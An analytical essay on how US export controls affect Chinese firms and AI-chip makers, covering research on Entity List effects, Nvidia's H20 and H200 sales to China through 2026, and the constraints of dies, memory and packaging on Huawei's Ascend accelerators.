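The damage to these firms' business may be much larger than the damage to their research. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) followed 149 Entity List firms between 2012 and 2024 in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, a paper from the American research organisation MITRE. Being listed reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, averaged over the following five years. Revenue fell soonest at electronics and computer firms. The average firm still had enough assets to cover its debts.

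Those figures are hard to reconcile with Hayakawa and Yang, who found no significant change in revenue. The difference may be partly because publicly traded companies can raise money more easily than the firms in the MITRE sample, which had about 640 employees on average. The MITRE sample covers 149 of the 1,227 Chinese names on the list. It could understate the harm because it leaves out firms without three years of accounts after joining, including any that closed quickly. It could also overstate the harm because Albertson and colleagues can't see sales that a firm moves to a new company that isn't on the list.

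### Why the results differ

A firm hit by the 2007 rule lost some inputs but could still buy almost everything else from America, and it kept nearly all its sales. A firm on the Entity List loses access to most American goods and software at once, and customers may avoid it as a risk. Both have a reason to invent substitutes, but the Entity List firm may not have the money. This is probably the main reason the 2007 rule seems to have encouraged research more than the Entity List has. The length of the studies may also contribute to the difference, since Liu and colleagues had six years of data after the rule began, while Hayakawa and Yang had about two years after each firm joined the list.

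Listed firms also differ from the firms they are compared with, which could hide or exaggerate an effect. US officials choose firms for the Entity List because they look advanced, and Hayakawa and Yang find that productive firms with large subsidies are the most likely to be added. Such firms might have increased their R&D anyway. Hu and colleagues don't adjust for this, so their estimate of the effect on R&D is probably too high.

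These comparisons can just as easily err in the opposite direction, because they miss any effect that the controls have on both groups. Firms outside the list may raise their own R&D for fear of being next, and controls do seem to affect them. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers of newly restricted Chinese firms also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with their other Chinese customers.

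Subsidies also make the results harder to interpret. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies rose at the firms Washington treats most strictly, while firms with a better chance of a licence built up their inventories instead. Steady R&D at an Entity List firm might therefore mean that the controls had little effect, or that Beijing's subsidies offset the damage. Someone advising Washington on whether to ban a product should count the subsidy as one of the ban's effects, but someone studying whether losing access by itself makes firms more inventive should exclude it. None of these studies fully excludes it, and none counts what the money could have done elsewhere in the Chinese economy.

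Patent counts are a particularly poor measure of invention in China during these years. Local governments subsidised applications, and firms with more patents could qualify more easily for grants and tax breaks. Hayakawa and Yang cite research that found strategic patenting especially common among makers of computers and telecommunications equipment between 2007 and 2011, just after the 2007 rule took effect. The largest group of goods the rule controlled was electrical machinery and parts, which includes semiconductors.

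Liu and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that granted patents rose as well as applications. Since 2008 Chinese law has barred patents on anything already known abroad, so examiners should reject simple copies. But a granted patent may cover an idea that no factory ever uses. Cao and colleagues count citations, which better reflect an invention's value, and on that measure the Entity List did more harm.

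### What happened to suppliers

Controls take customers away from American suppliers, and some of those customers switch to Chinese suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues studied 156 American companies that sold to Chinese firms on the Entity List or two similar lists. In the weeks after Washington restricted a customer, the companies' share prices fell by an average of 2.5% relative to what the wider market would predict, a loss in market value of about $857 million per company and $130 billion altogether. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and they cut 6.6% of their jobs. Over the next three years, they didn't find enough new customers at home or in allied countries to replace those they had lost.

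The Chinese firms adjusted more easily. They found new Chinese suppliers and ended up with about as many suppliers as before, though that count doesn't show whether the new parts were as good as the old ones. Companies outside the United States that already sold to them also gained revenue, especially those in countries allied with America. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which sold more to restricted Chinese firms until the Dutch government limited those sales too.

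Foreign suppliers haven't always gained. In 2020, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to Huawei from other countries. Japan didn't export such chips, but a column on VoxEU reports that exports by Huawei's Japanese suppliers still fell that year, particularly to Chinese companies with which they had no ownership ties. The suppliers moved some of their exports to less risky countries, and their overall business suffered little.

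Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, studied Chinese suppliers in more detail. In the eleven days around the announcement that a customer would be added to the Entity List, American suppliers' shares did worse than expected and Chinese suppliers' shares did better. The Chinese suppliers later earned higher profits. They also found that Entity List firms increased their R&D and patenting, as did publicly traded firms that imported the same kinds of goods from the United States. These increases conflict with the findings of the World Bank paper and Hayakawa and Yang, and support the idea that firms outside the list react too.

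This is a preliminary draft with a small sample. Its 126 publicly traded suppliers come mainly from lists of each company's five largest customers and suppliers, and only 74 of them were definitely suppliers before the restriction. Companies that began supplying an Entity List firm afterwards had gained new business, so including them in a study of profits would make the controls look better for suppliers than they were. The share-price result has less of this problem because it uses companies that were already suppliers.

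### Japan and South Korea, 2019

A dispute between Japan and South Korea, both American allies, shows what can happen when buyers and domestic suppliers are both strong. In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals for which Samsung and other Korean companies depended heavily on Japanese makers. Japan cited weak Korean controls on sensitive goods. South Korea saw the move as retaliation for court rulings ordering Japanese companies to compensate Koreans who had done forced labour before 1945. The time Korean companies took to replace the chemicals varied widely.

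Hydrogen fluoride, which factories use to clean and etch wafers, was the quickest to replace. Soulbrain, a Korean company that already made it, expanded its high-purity plant within months. SK Materials, also Korean, began mass-producing the gas form in June 2020. Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern, was much harder to replace, especially the type used in the most advanced lithography machines. Japan approved the first shipment in August 2019, and Samsung kept buying mainly from Japanese makers. The American company DuPont agreed in January 2020 to make advanced photoresist in South Korea, but the Korean company Dongjin Semichem didn't pass Samsung's tests with its own version until late 2021. The third chemical, fluorinated polyimide, is a plastic for flexible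 screens. Samsung had used it in its first folding phone but switched to very thin glass for the next one, in early 2020.

Korean chip factories kept running throughout, and Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023. The controls most helped Korean chemical makers that were already close to the required quality. Before the dispute, Samsung had little reason to spend time testing Korean hydrogen fluoride, because the Japanese product worked. Once its supply was in doubt, it had a strong reason to, and the government was also spending heavily on domestic materials. Korean suppliers had lacked feedback from Samsung, just as Huawei lacks it from customers who can buy all the Nvidia chips they want.

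The case is a weak test of a full ban, because Japan slowed shipments more than it stopped them. If Japan had refused every licence for advanced photoresist, Samsung's most advanced production lines might have had to stop long before late 2021.

### From lost inputs to finished accelerators

When the US bans an Nvidia chip, Chinese AI companies lose an input, as Chinese importers did in 2007. We should expect them to put more effort into working around the loss, as DeepSeek did by turning to Ascend. Huawei is in the position of the Chinese companies that made the controlled goods, so the results for those suppliers are the most relevant to Huang's claim that export controls help Huawei. They mostly support him. After controls, Chinese suppliers filed more patents on the controlled goods, gained customers and earned higher profits.

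The World Bank paper's negative result matters much less to the question of accelerator access. Entity List firms lost patents mainly because they stopped working with American inventors, and whether Huawei's engineers can work with them doesn't depend on whether DeepSeek can buy an H200. Most of the revenue losses in the MITRE study are likewise evidence about putting Huawei on the Entity List. Washington did that in 2019 and could keep Huawei on the list whether or not it allows accelerator sales to Huawei's customers.

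But Huawei and SMIC are on the list, unlike most of the suppliers in these studies, so they have to serve their new customers with fewer inputs. Hayakawa and Yang report that Huawei's R&D spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022. It had already risen from 59.6 billion in 2015, so its growth slowed from about 19% a year before the listing to 12% a year after it. Huawei may have spent more than it would have without the controls, since they badly hurt its sales and profits, but the figures don't show that it did.

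The supplier studies also measure patents, profits and share prices, and none of them counts how many of the controlled goods Chinese companies later made. A patent on a better accelerator doesn't increase output until a foundry can make the chip. Soulbrain could buy the equipment for a larger plant, and the suppliers in the 2007 study could still buy most foreign machinery. SMIC doesn't have that access, so extra customers and better designs may do less for Huawei's output than they did for Soulbrain's.

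Substitutes weaken the effect too. Imports of the controlled goods fell by more than half after 2007, and that shortage created an opportunity for Chinese suppliers. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, can still use the Nvidia chips they already own and rent others abroad, within the limits Washington set in November 2026. The more computing they can get that way, the less pressure they face to buy from Huawei.

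These studies all examine governments imposing controls, whereas the H200 decision loosened them, and loosening a control may not undo its effects. Suppose a ban leads Huawei to spend $1 billion on a new accelerator design and persuades DeepSeek to rewrite its software for it. If Nvidia then returns, Huawei loses sales and some of the money for its next design, but it keeps the first design and DeepSeek keeps the software. Chinese suppliers therefore probably gain more from a ban than they would lose if the same imports came back a few years later, at least until they need to pay for the next generation of accelerators.

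## Sales of foreign and domestic accelerators in China, 2022 to 2026

Washington has changed what Nvidia may sell to China at least five times since October 2022, and Beijing has added limits of its own since the summer of 2025. Chinese companies could therefore import plenty of American accelerators in some periods and almost none in others. If imports crowd out domestic chips, Huawei and its smaller rivals should have done better when imports were scarce.

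### Weaker chips for China

The US Commerce Department's October 2022 rule barred only accelerators that exceeded both a limit on calculating speed and a limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia cut the link speed of its best chip, the H100, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, left its calculating speed unchanged, and sold the result in China as the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

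In October 2023 the US Commerce Department replaced its limit on link speed between chips with limits based on processing performance, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's total processing performance but about a fifth more memory bandwidth. This made it poor for training models but quite good for inference (running a trained model).

Nvidia sold about a million chips in China in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made about 200,000. Nvidia's annual reports list revenue from China and Hong Kong of $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023, $10.3 billion the next year and $17.1 billion the year after. These figures include graphics cards for games, but they show that the first two rounds of controls did not shrink Nvidia's Chinese business.

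On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, which stopped sales at once. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

### Beijing turns buyers away

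On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20 that could let an outsider track or disable the chip. Nvidia said it had built none. In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the regulator told the big internet companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip with reduced performance. Customs officers stepped up inspections in October.

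By November Beijing had also told data centres with state funding to use only domestic accelerators. Those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. Several provincial governments cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that ran on domestic chips, which use more power for the same work. These rules created much of the state-guaranteed demand that IFP had predicted.

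Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to 26 October 2025, and large orders never came, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Sales were about 1% of those in the spring quarter, even though Washington was again willing to license the chip. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Beijing's instructions more likely caused so sudden a fall, since Chinese chips can't have improved that much in six months.

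### Permission to sell the H200

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the H100's processor and more memory. Days earlier, when reporters asked Huang whether Beijing would let companies buy it, he said, "We have no clue" (Taipei Times, 2025). Members of both parties in Congress objected to the sale. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned Nvidia that China "will rip off its technology" (The National, *Nvidia and Trump criticised after China H200 announcement*, 2025), though copying would take only a few chips.

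In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export H200s to China case by case. Its rule capped these exports at half the number sold to American customers and required testing in the United States. The government charged a 25% tariff when the chips arrived from TSMC for testing. That same week, Chinese customs officers told import agents that the H200 was not allowed into China.

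By May Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But on 14 July the Commerce Department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Beijing loosened its restrictions slightly that summer, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should use Chinese processors first for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US licences allowed far more. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, or as many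 as a million for all ten, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200s by 19 August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Several other internet companies got similar amounts by November. Nvidia wrote in a filing that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its licences covered, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

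On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason. Her statement is clearer evidence of a halt than the omission of China from Nvidia's forecast, because Nvidia had also left China out of its August forecast and then sold $2.4 billion of those chips there in the quarter it covered. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said the board was "living in a world" where national security was changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). He could have been referring to the US or the Chinese government.

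Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. No reports of shipments resuming had appeared by 5 December, though he was still arguing for shipments. In remarks prepared for House investigators on 1 December, he compared giving up the Chinese market to the West's loss of 5G network equipment to Huawei.

### How many H200s did Nvidia sell?

The $2.4 billion in sales can't include all 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, because that would mean a price of $4,000 each. At an assumed price of $25,000, $2.4 billion is about 96,000 chips. In the previous quarter, H200 sales to Chinese customers were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so under $1 billion, or fewer than 40,000 chips at the same price. Nvidia had therefore probably sold fewer than 140,000 by late October. Either it had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales, or the two people who described the stockpile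 to Reuters overstated it.

At least some of the chips did reach users by other routes. Three people told Reuters that intermediaries had shipped small quantities into the mainland. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nobody has a good count of these chips.

Prices suggest that the chips allowed in fell far short of what buyers wanted. By the end of October, an unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Higher memory prices probably account for part of the rise, but few buyers would have paid that much if Huawei's accelerators had been close substitutes and easy to get.

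The internet companies also tried to buy the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card weak enough to export. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Together, the orders are worth nearly three times the revenue Huawei expected from accelerators in 2026. But Nvidia had told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, and a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of its order has reason to order ten times what it needs. The orders are good evidence that these companies still want Nvidia hardware, but they don't reliably show how much.

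### What Chinese chip makers sold

Huawei doesn't publish its accelerator sales. Press reports put them at about $7.5 billion in 2025 and say the company expected about $12 billion in 2026, a rise of 60%. The smaller makers publish revenue in their annual reports, quarterly accounts and share prospectuses.

| Revenue, billion yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Part of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 5.13 | 6.01 | 9.16 | 9.49 (nine months) |
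| Cambricon | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.17 | 4.61 (nine months) |
| MetaX | Under 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.32 (three months) |
| Moore Threads | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.70 (six months) |
| Biren | Under 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.06 (six months) |

Hygon earns most of its money from ordinary server processors, so its revenue is a poor measure of its accelerator sales. In 2024 the other four companies together sold about 2.7 billion yuan of chips and related products, while Nvidia's Chinese revenue was roughly 120 billion yuan.

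### Zero, 8% or 55%

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market differ mainly because they count different products in different periods.

| Who | Nvidia's share | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, May 2025 | 50% | China's AI chip market, down from nearly 95% four years earlier |
| Huang, October 2025 | 0% | New sales of data-centre accelerators at that moment |
| IDC, a market research firm | 55% | Accelerator cards of every size shipped in China during 2025 |
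| Bernstein, a brokerage | 8% | A forecast, down from 66% in 2024 |

Huang's claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was zero was nearly right when he made it, since Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in China that quarter. IDC's figure of 55% for Nvidia is higher because it covers all of 2025, including the months before the April ban, and includes small cards that Huang leaves out. IDC estimated that Chinese makers shipped about 1.65 million cards that year, 41% of the total, and that Huawei shipped about half of those.

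By the autumn of 2026, an estimate of zero for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was clearly wrong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s in China in the quarter to October, while Huawei sold about $3 billion of accelerators if it was selling at the rate it expected for the year. If Huawei again makes half of all domestic sales, Chinese makers will sell about $24 billion of accelerators in 2026. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales, at no more than $3.4 billion, would then be at most 12% of the combined total, so Bernstein's 8% is a reasonable guess for the year, if a little low. The Chinese sales matter little to Nvidia, since they were about 2% of the $107.6 billion it earned from data centres worldwide in the quarter to October.

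### Did domestic sales slow when imports were high?

In 2024, the best year for access to foreign chips since the export controls began, Nvidia's Chinese revenue rose by two-thirds, and the combined revenue of Cambricon, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren nearly tripled. Huawei had more orders than it could fill. ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and had received fewer than 30,000 by July, according to a Reuters report at the time. Imports therefore probably took few sales from Huawei that year.

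Cambricon's revenue began to rise sharply before the US banned H20 sales to China in April 2025. It was about 0.12 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2024, 0.99 billion in the fourth and 1.11 billion in the first quarter of 2025, while Nvidia was still shipping H20s in quantity. After the ban, it rose to 1.77 billion in the second quarter, then stayed flat at 1.73 billion in the third.

The rise after April fits Huang's argument, but the ban can't explain all of it. Chips take months to make, so many of those Cambricon sold in the second quarter must have been in production or in stock before April. Sales were flat in the third quarter even though Nvidia was almost absent from the market, which suggests that Cambricon was short of chips rather than customers.

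Cambricon is the one exception. Its revenue fell by 3% in 2023, while Nvidia's Chinese sales rose by almost 80%. But Washington had put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022, cutting it off from TSMC, which makes it hard to attribute the fall to competition from Nvidia. Washington added Biren to the list in October 2023, but Biren's revenue grew more than fivefold the next year, though from almost nothing.

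Same-year revenue can't show displacement over several years. If Chinese internet companies had been unable to buy H800s, Cambricon might have built up faster from 2022, and an investor might have put more money into Biren.

### What else changed

The comparison between 2024 and the following two years is worse than it looks, because almost everything changed at once.

- DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, set off a race among Chinese companies to offer AI services. Demand for inference grew enormously, and inference is the work that Chinese accelerators do best.
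- Beijing's bans on foreign chips in state-funded data centres, its customs inspections and the cheap electricity all arrived in the second half of 2025. Domestic makers would have gained from these even if Washington had never restricted the H20.
- The government offered chip makers far more money, and SMIC and others were adding factory lines that they had planned years earlier.
- Huawei was using up dies that TSMC had made for it in 2023 and 2024, so part of what it sold in 2025 depended on what it had obtained before.

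Each of these would have raised domestic sales while Nvidia was absent, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the ban's effect.

The figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2024 is far below IDC's count of about 820,000 domestic cards shipped in China that year. IDC includes small inference cards and other makers, which probably explains most of the gap. Comparing the Huawei figure for 2024 with IDC's count for 2025 would therefore show a large jump in Chinese output that is partly a change of definition. IDC's own counts show domestic shipments doubling, from 820,000 in 2024 to 1.65 million in 2025.

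IDC's counts also show foreign shipments growing over the same year, from about 1.9 million cards to 2.4 million. So China did import accelerators in 2025, whatever happened to the H20 after April. Foreign and domestic shipments both grew because the market grew by about half. That would be expected if domestic makers were selling nearly all they could produce, but also if each import had displaced some domestic sales in a market growing fast enough to hide the loss.

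### What Beijing's quota shows about its own view

Beijing has been able to let in 600,000 H200s that Chinese companies want. If the Ascend 910C does about 60% of an H100's work, as DeepSeek estimates, those H200s would do the work of about a million 910Cs. That is more than all the accelerator cards IDC credits to Huawei in 2025. Refusing them means giving up a lot of computing power, so the refusal is some evidence of what Chinese officials fear.

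Fear of another American cut-off, one of Brookings's explanations, accounts for the refusal of H200s less well than it first seems. Companies could keep using the H200s they owned if Washington blocked sales again. A government worried only about supply would therefore want to stockpile the chips while it could, as Chinese companies have done with other controlled goods. Stockpiling would not remove the worry that developers will become dependent on CUDA, but the internet companies already have years of CUDA code.

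Security worries explain the treatment of state data centres better than the rules for private companies. If officials believed that the H200 had a backdoor, they probably wouldn't make an exception to let DeepSeek and ByteDance train their best models on it.

The division between training and inference is what one would expect if the government were worried about foreign chips crowding out domestic ones. Chinese accelerators are weakest at training, where refusing the H200 would hurt the AI companies most and gain Huawei the fewest sales. They are most competitive at inference, the larger and faster-growing market. Japan's chip quotas worked similarly in the early 1970s. Keeping most of the licensed chips outside the mainland fits the same concern, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre displaces fewer Huawei orders than one in Beijing.

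Beijing kept out most H200s after Washington offered them. McGuire's idea that Beijing was bargaining for better chips would explain this only if Chinese officials were holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

If Chinese officials fear crowding out, they must be thinking about later years, because few domestic chips were going unsold in 2026. A quota persuades Huawei and its investors that its new factories will have customers, and it pushes AI companies to adapt their software before those factories open. But China's leadership has also made self-reliance a goal in itself, so officials would probably favour Huawei even if they thought imports did it little harm.

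## What limits Chinese accelerator output

The number of accelerators China can import before domestic makers lose sales depends on K, the number Chinese companies can build in a year. The scarcest of three inputs (processor dies, memory and packaging) determines K.

In late 2026, Chinese makers clearly could not produce enough chips to meet demand. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). In September, Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies had raised prices by 20% to 50% in two months (*China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, 2026). ByteDance needed chips so badly that Iluvatar CoreX, one of the smaller companies, gave it processors reserved for Iluvatar's own use. If imports were crowding these companies out, they would have unsold stock and falling prices.

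But few H200s had arrived by then, so the shortage doesn't show what a large influx would do. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* ("Huawei 43%, Cambricon 11%"), an opinion column that gives few sources, puts demand for Chinese AI chips in 2026 at about 4.2 million and supply at 2.6 million. If it is roughly right, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, equivalent to about a million 910Cs, would still have left domestic makers with more orders than they could fill.

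### Processor dies

Huawei relied largely on dies from TSMC for its Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, count more than 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained through intermediaries in breach of US controls. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. The 910B has one die and the 910C has two, so those accelerators needed roughly 2 million dies, which TSMC's dies alone could have covered. They expected the stock to run out by the middle of 2026, leaving SMIC to supply the dies Huawei needed after that.

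SMIC can't buy the best lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government doesn't let it sell them to China. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the finest layers two to four times each. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that this takes one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC's method. It also estimates that SMIC's newest process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and has yields as low as 20%.

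Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, because a larger one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land evenly across a wafer, then

share of dies that work = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies a D of about 0.0026. The table applies the same defect rate to Huawei's accelerators.

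| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | About 80 | About 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Accelerators per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| Wafers a month to make 1 million accelerators a year | 11,700 | 3,300 |

By using smaller dies, Huawei gets about three and a half times as many accelerators from each wafer, although each 950 contains less silicon.

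Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's lines at 7-nanometre class or better will process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025, and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. At the yields in the table, that would take about 11,000 wafers a month, even if one package in five failed. This is less than a fifth of the capacity forecast for 2026, which supports Patel and colleagues' view that SMIC is no longer the bottleneck.

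The TMTPost column claims that SMIC is the bottleneck, but its figures are hard to reconcile. It says Huawei gets 15,000 wafers a month, or 43% of the total, which implies a total of 35,000. Yet it also says SMIC is aiming for 70,000 by the end of 2026. Even 15,000 would be enough for Huawei's accelerators, but its phone processors use the same kind of line, and 40 million of them would need another 10,000 wafers a month. Huawei therefore has to choose between phones and accelerators on the column's figures, but can make both on Patel and colleagues' figures.

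Smaller designers may be short of wafers. According to the column, Cambricon gets 9% to 11% of the capacity, Alibaba's chip unit gets 5% to 8%, and start-ups such as Biren and Moore Threads come last. The column attributes these shares to national priorities, state shareholders and the local governments that co-own SMIC's factories. If the start-ups are short of wafers, imports threaten them less in the short term than their lack of guaranteed buyers suggests, because a company that can't get wafers has few sales to lose.

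The American Enterprise Institute considers the manufacture of processor dies the most consequential bottleneck and the hardest to remove, but it thinks China's DUV machines can almost certainly print the 1.6 million dies that Huawei wants in 2026. Those would make only 800,000 two-die accelerators, so Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million can be right only if Huawei has raised its target or has many TSMC dies left.

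### Memory

Huawei's other stockpile was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates. They put the total Chinese stockpile at 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million from Samsung. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the total stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million accelerators.

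Patel and colleagues expected the HBM stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. They thought CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for at most 300,000 910Cs, but estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million if memory were unlimited. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography or on TSMC. Governments usually ask for what they need most, although Beijing may have thought HBM was the easiest concession to get.

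Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is five times higher than Patel and colleagues' forecast, mainly because Huawei found ways around the HBM shortage.

| Accelerator | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Remaining Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
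| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of these accelerators contain no conventional HBM. The 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The 950PR suits the first stage of inference, when the model reads the user's request, because that stage needs a lot of calculation and relatively little data from memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei uses it for the stage it affects least.

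The estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM now looks too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026), published in late November, found that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had reported small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reported that by late October CXMT was planning limited production within two months, with a yield of 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

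Huawei says the 950 series uses its own memory technology, called HiBL and HiZQ, but hasn't said who makes it. It has also designed a new kind of HBM, which it will present at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). It would still need a factory to make this memory. Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will largely use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some to find the memory themselves, according to Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026). This suggests that Huawei lacks a good domestic supplier.

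### Packaging, and what binds next

Packaging is China's strongest step. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI finds that US controls don't explicitly cover many of the tools for stacking chips directly on top of each other. These companies are also developing the stacking steps that turn CXMT's memory chips into HBM.

Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970 of 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20% more transistors into each square millimetre. Most of the improvement will have to come from larger dies or from more dies in each package. Larger dies fail more often, and a failed package wastes everything inside it. Packaging isn't limiting output now, but it could under Huawei's plans.

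Epoch AI agrees with Patel and colleagues that memory is the limit in 2026. It expects the main constraint to shift by 2028, which one can see by splitting Nvidia's lead over Huawei into two parts:

Nvidia's lead in compute = its lead in usable HBM × its lead in compute per gigabyte of HBM

Epoch AI estimates the first lead at 73-fold and the second at 2.7-fold in 2026, counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei. By 2028, it expects the first to fall to 11-fold as CXMT expands and the second to rise to ninefold as Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Huawei could narrow the second lead by putting more dies beside each memory stack, but that would use more of SMIC's wafers.

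CXMT can add memory more easily than SMIC can get better lithography machines. Once memory stops being the limit, access to those machines will matter more. The American Enterprise Institute and the TMTPost column may therefore be right about 2028, even if they are wrong about 2026.

### SMIC with the best machines

Without export controls on EUV machines, SMIC would have received its first one in 2019 and probably bought many more, the historian Chris Miller writes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). He thinks the Chinese government would have invested more in SMIC because its prospects would have been better, and that SMIC would have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. CXMT would also have been closer to making the best HBM.

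This goes further than the evidence allows. Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines and have still fallen well behind TSMC, so owning the machines doesn't guarantee good yields. Miller also calls China a marginal producer based partly on an official American figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025, about a quarter of what Patel and colleagues estimate. The direction of the argument is still sound, because SMIC has produced 7-nanometre chips without EUV and would surely have produced more with it.

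Equipment controls also limit how many sales Nvidia can take from Chinese chipmakers. With EUV machines, they might have had millions more accelerators to sell, and Nvidia could have taken many of those sales. As long as their output is small and sells out, Nvidia can take few. Miller says Chinese companies still want American chips because the equipment controls keep Huawei from making enough.

### Software, where imports do compete

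Even if Huawei sells every Ascend chip it makes, imports of Nvidia's chips can still hurt it, because developers who are busy with Nvidia's chips aren't improving the software for Huawei's. Huawei first released CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, in 2018, and Epoch AI judges it to be years behind. Nvidia improved CUDA partly by working with leading AI companies, whose engineers push the chips hard enough to reveal faults that ordinary customers never see. What matters is therefore which chips the best engineers work on, and Huawei can't ensure that they work on its own just by running its factories at full capacity.

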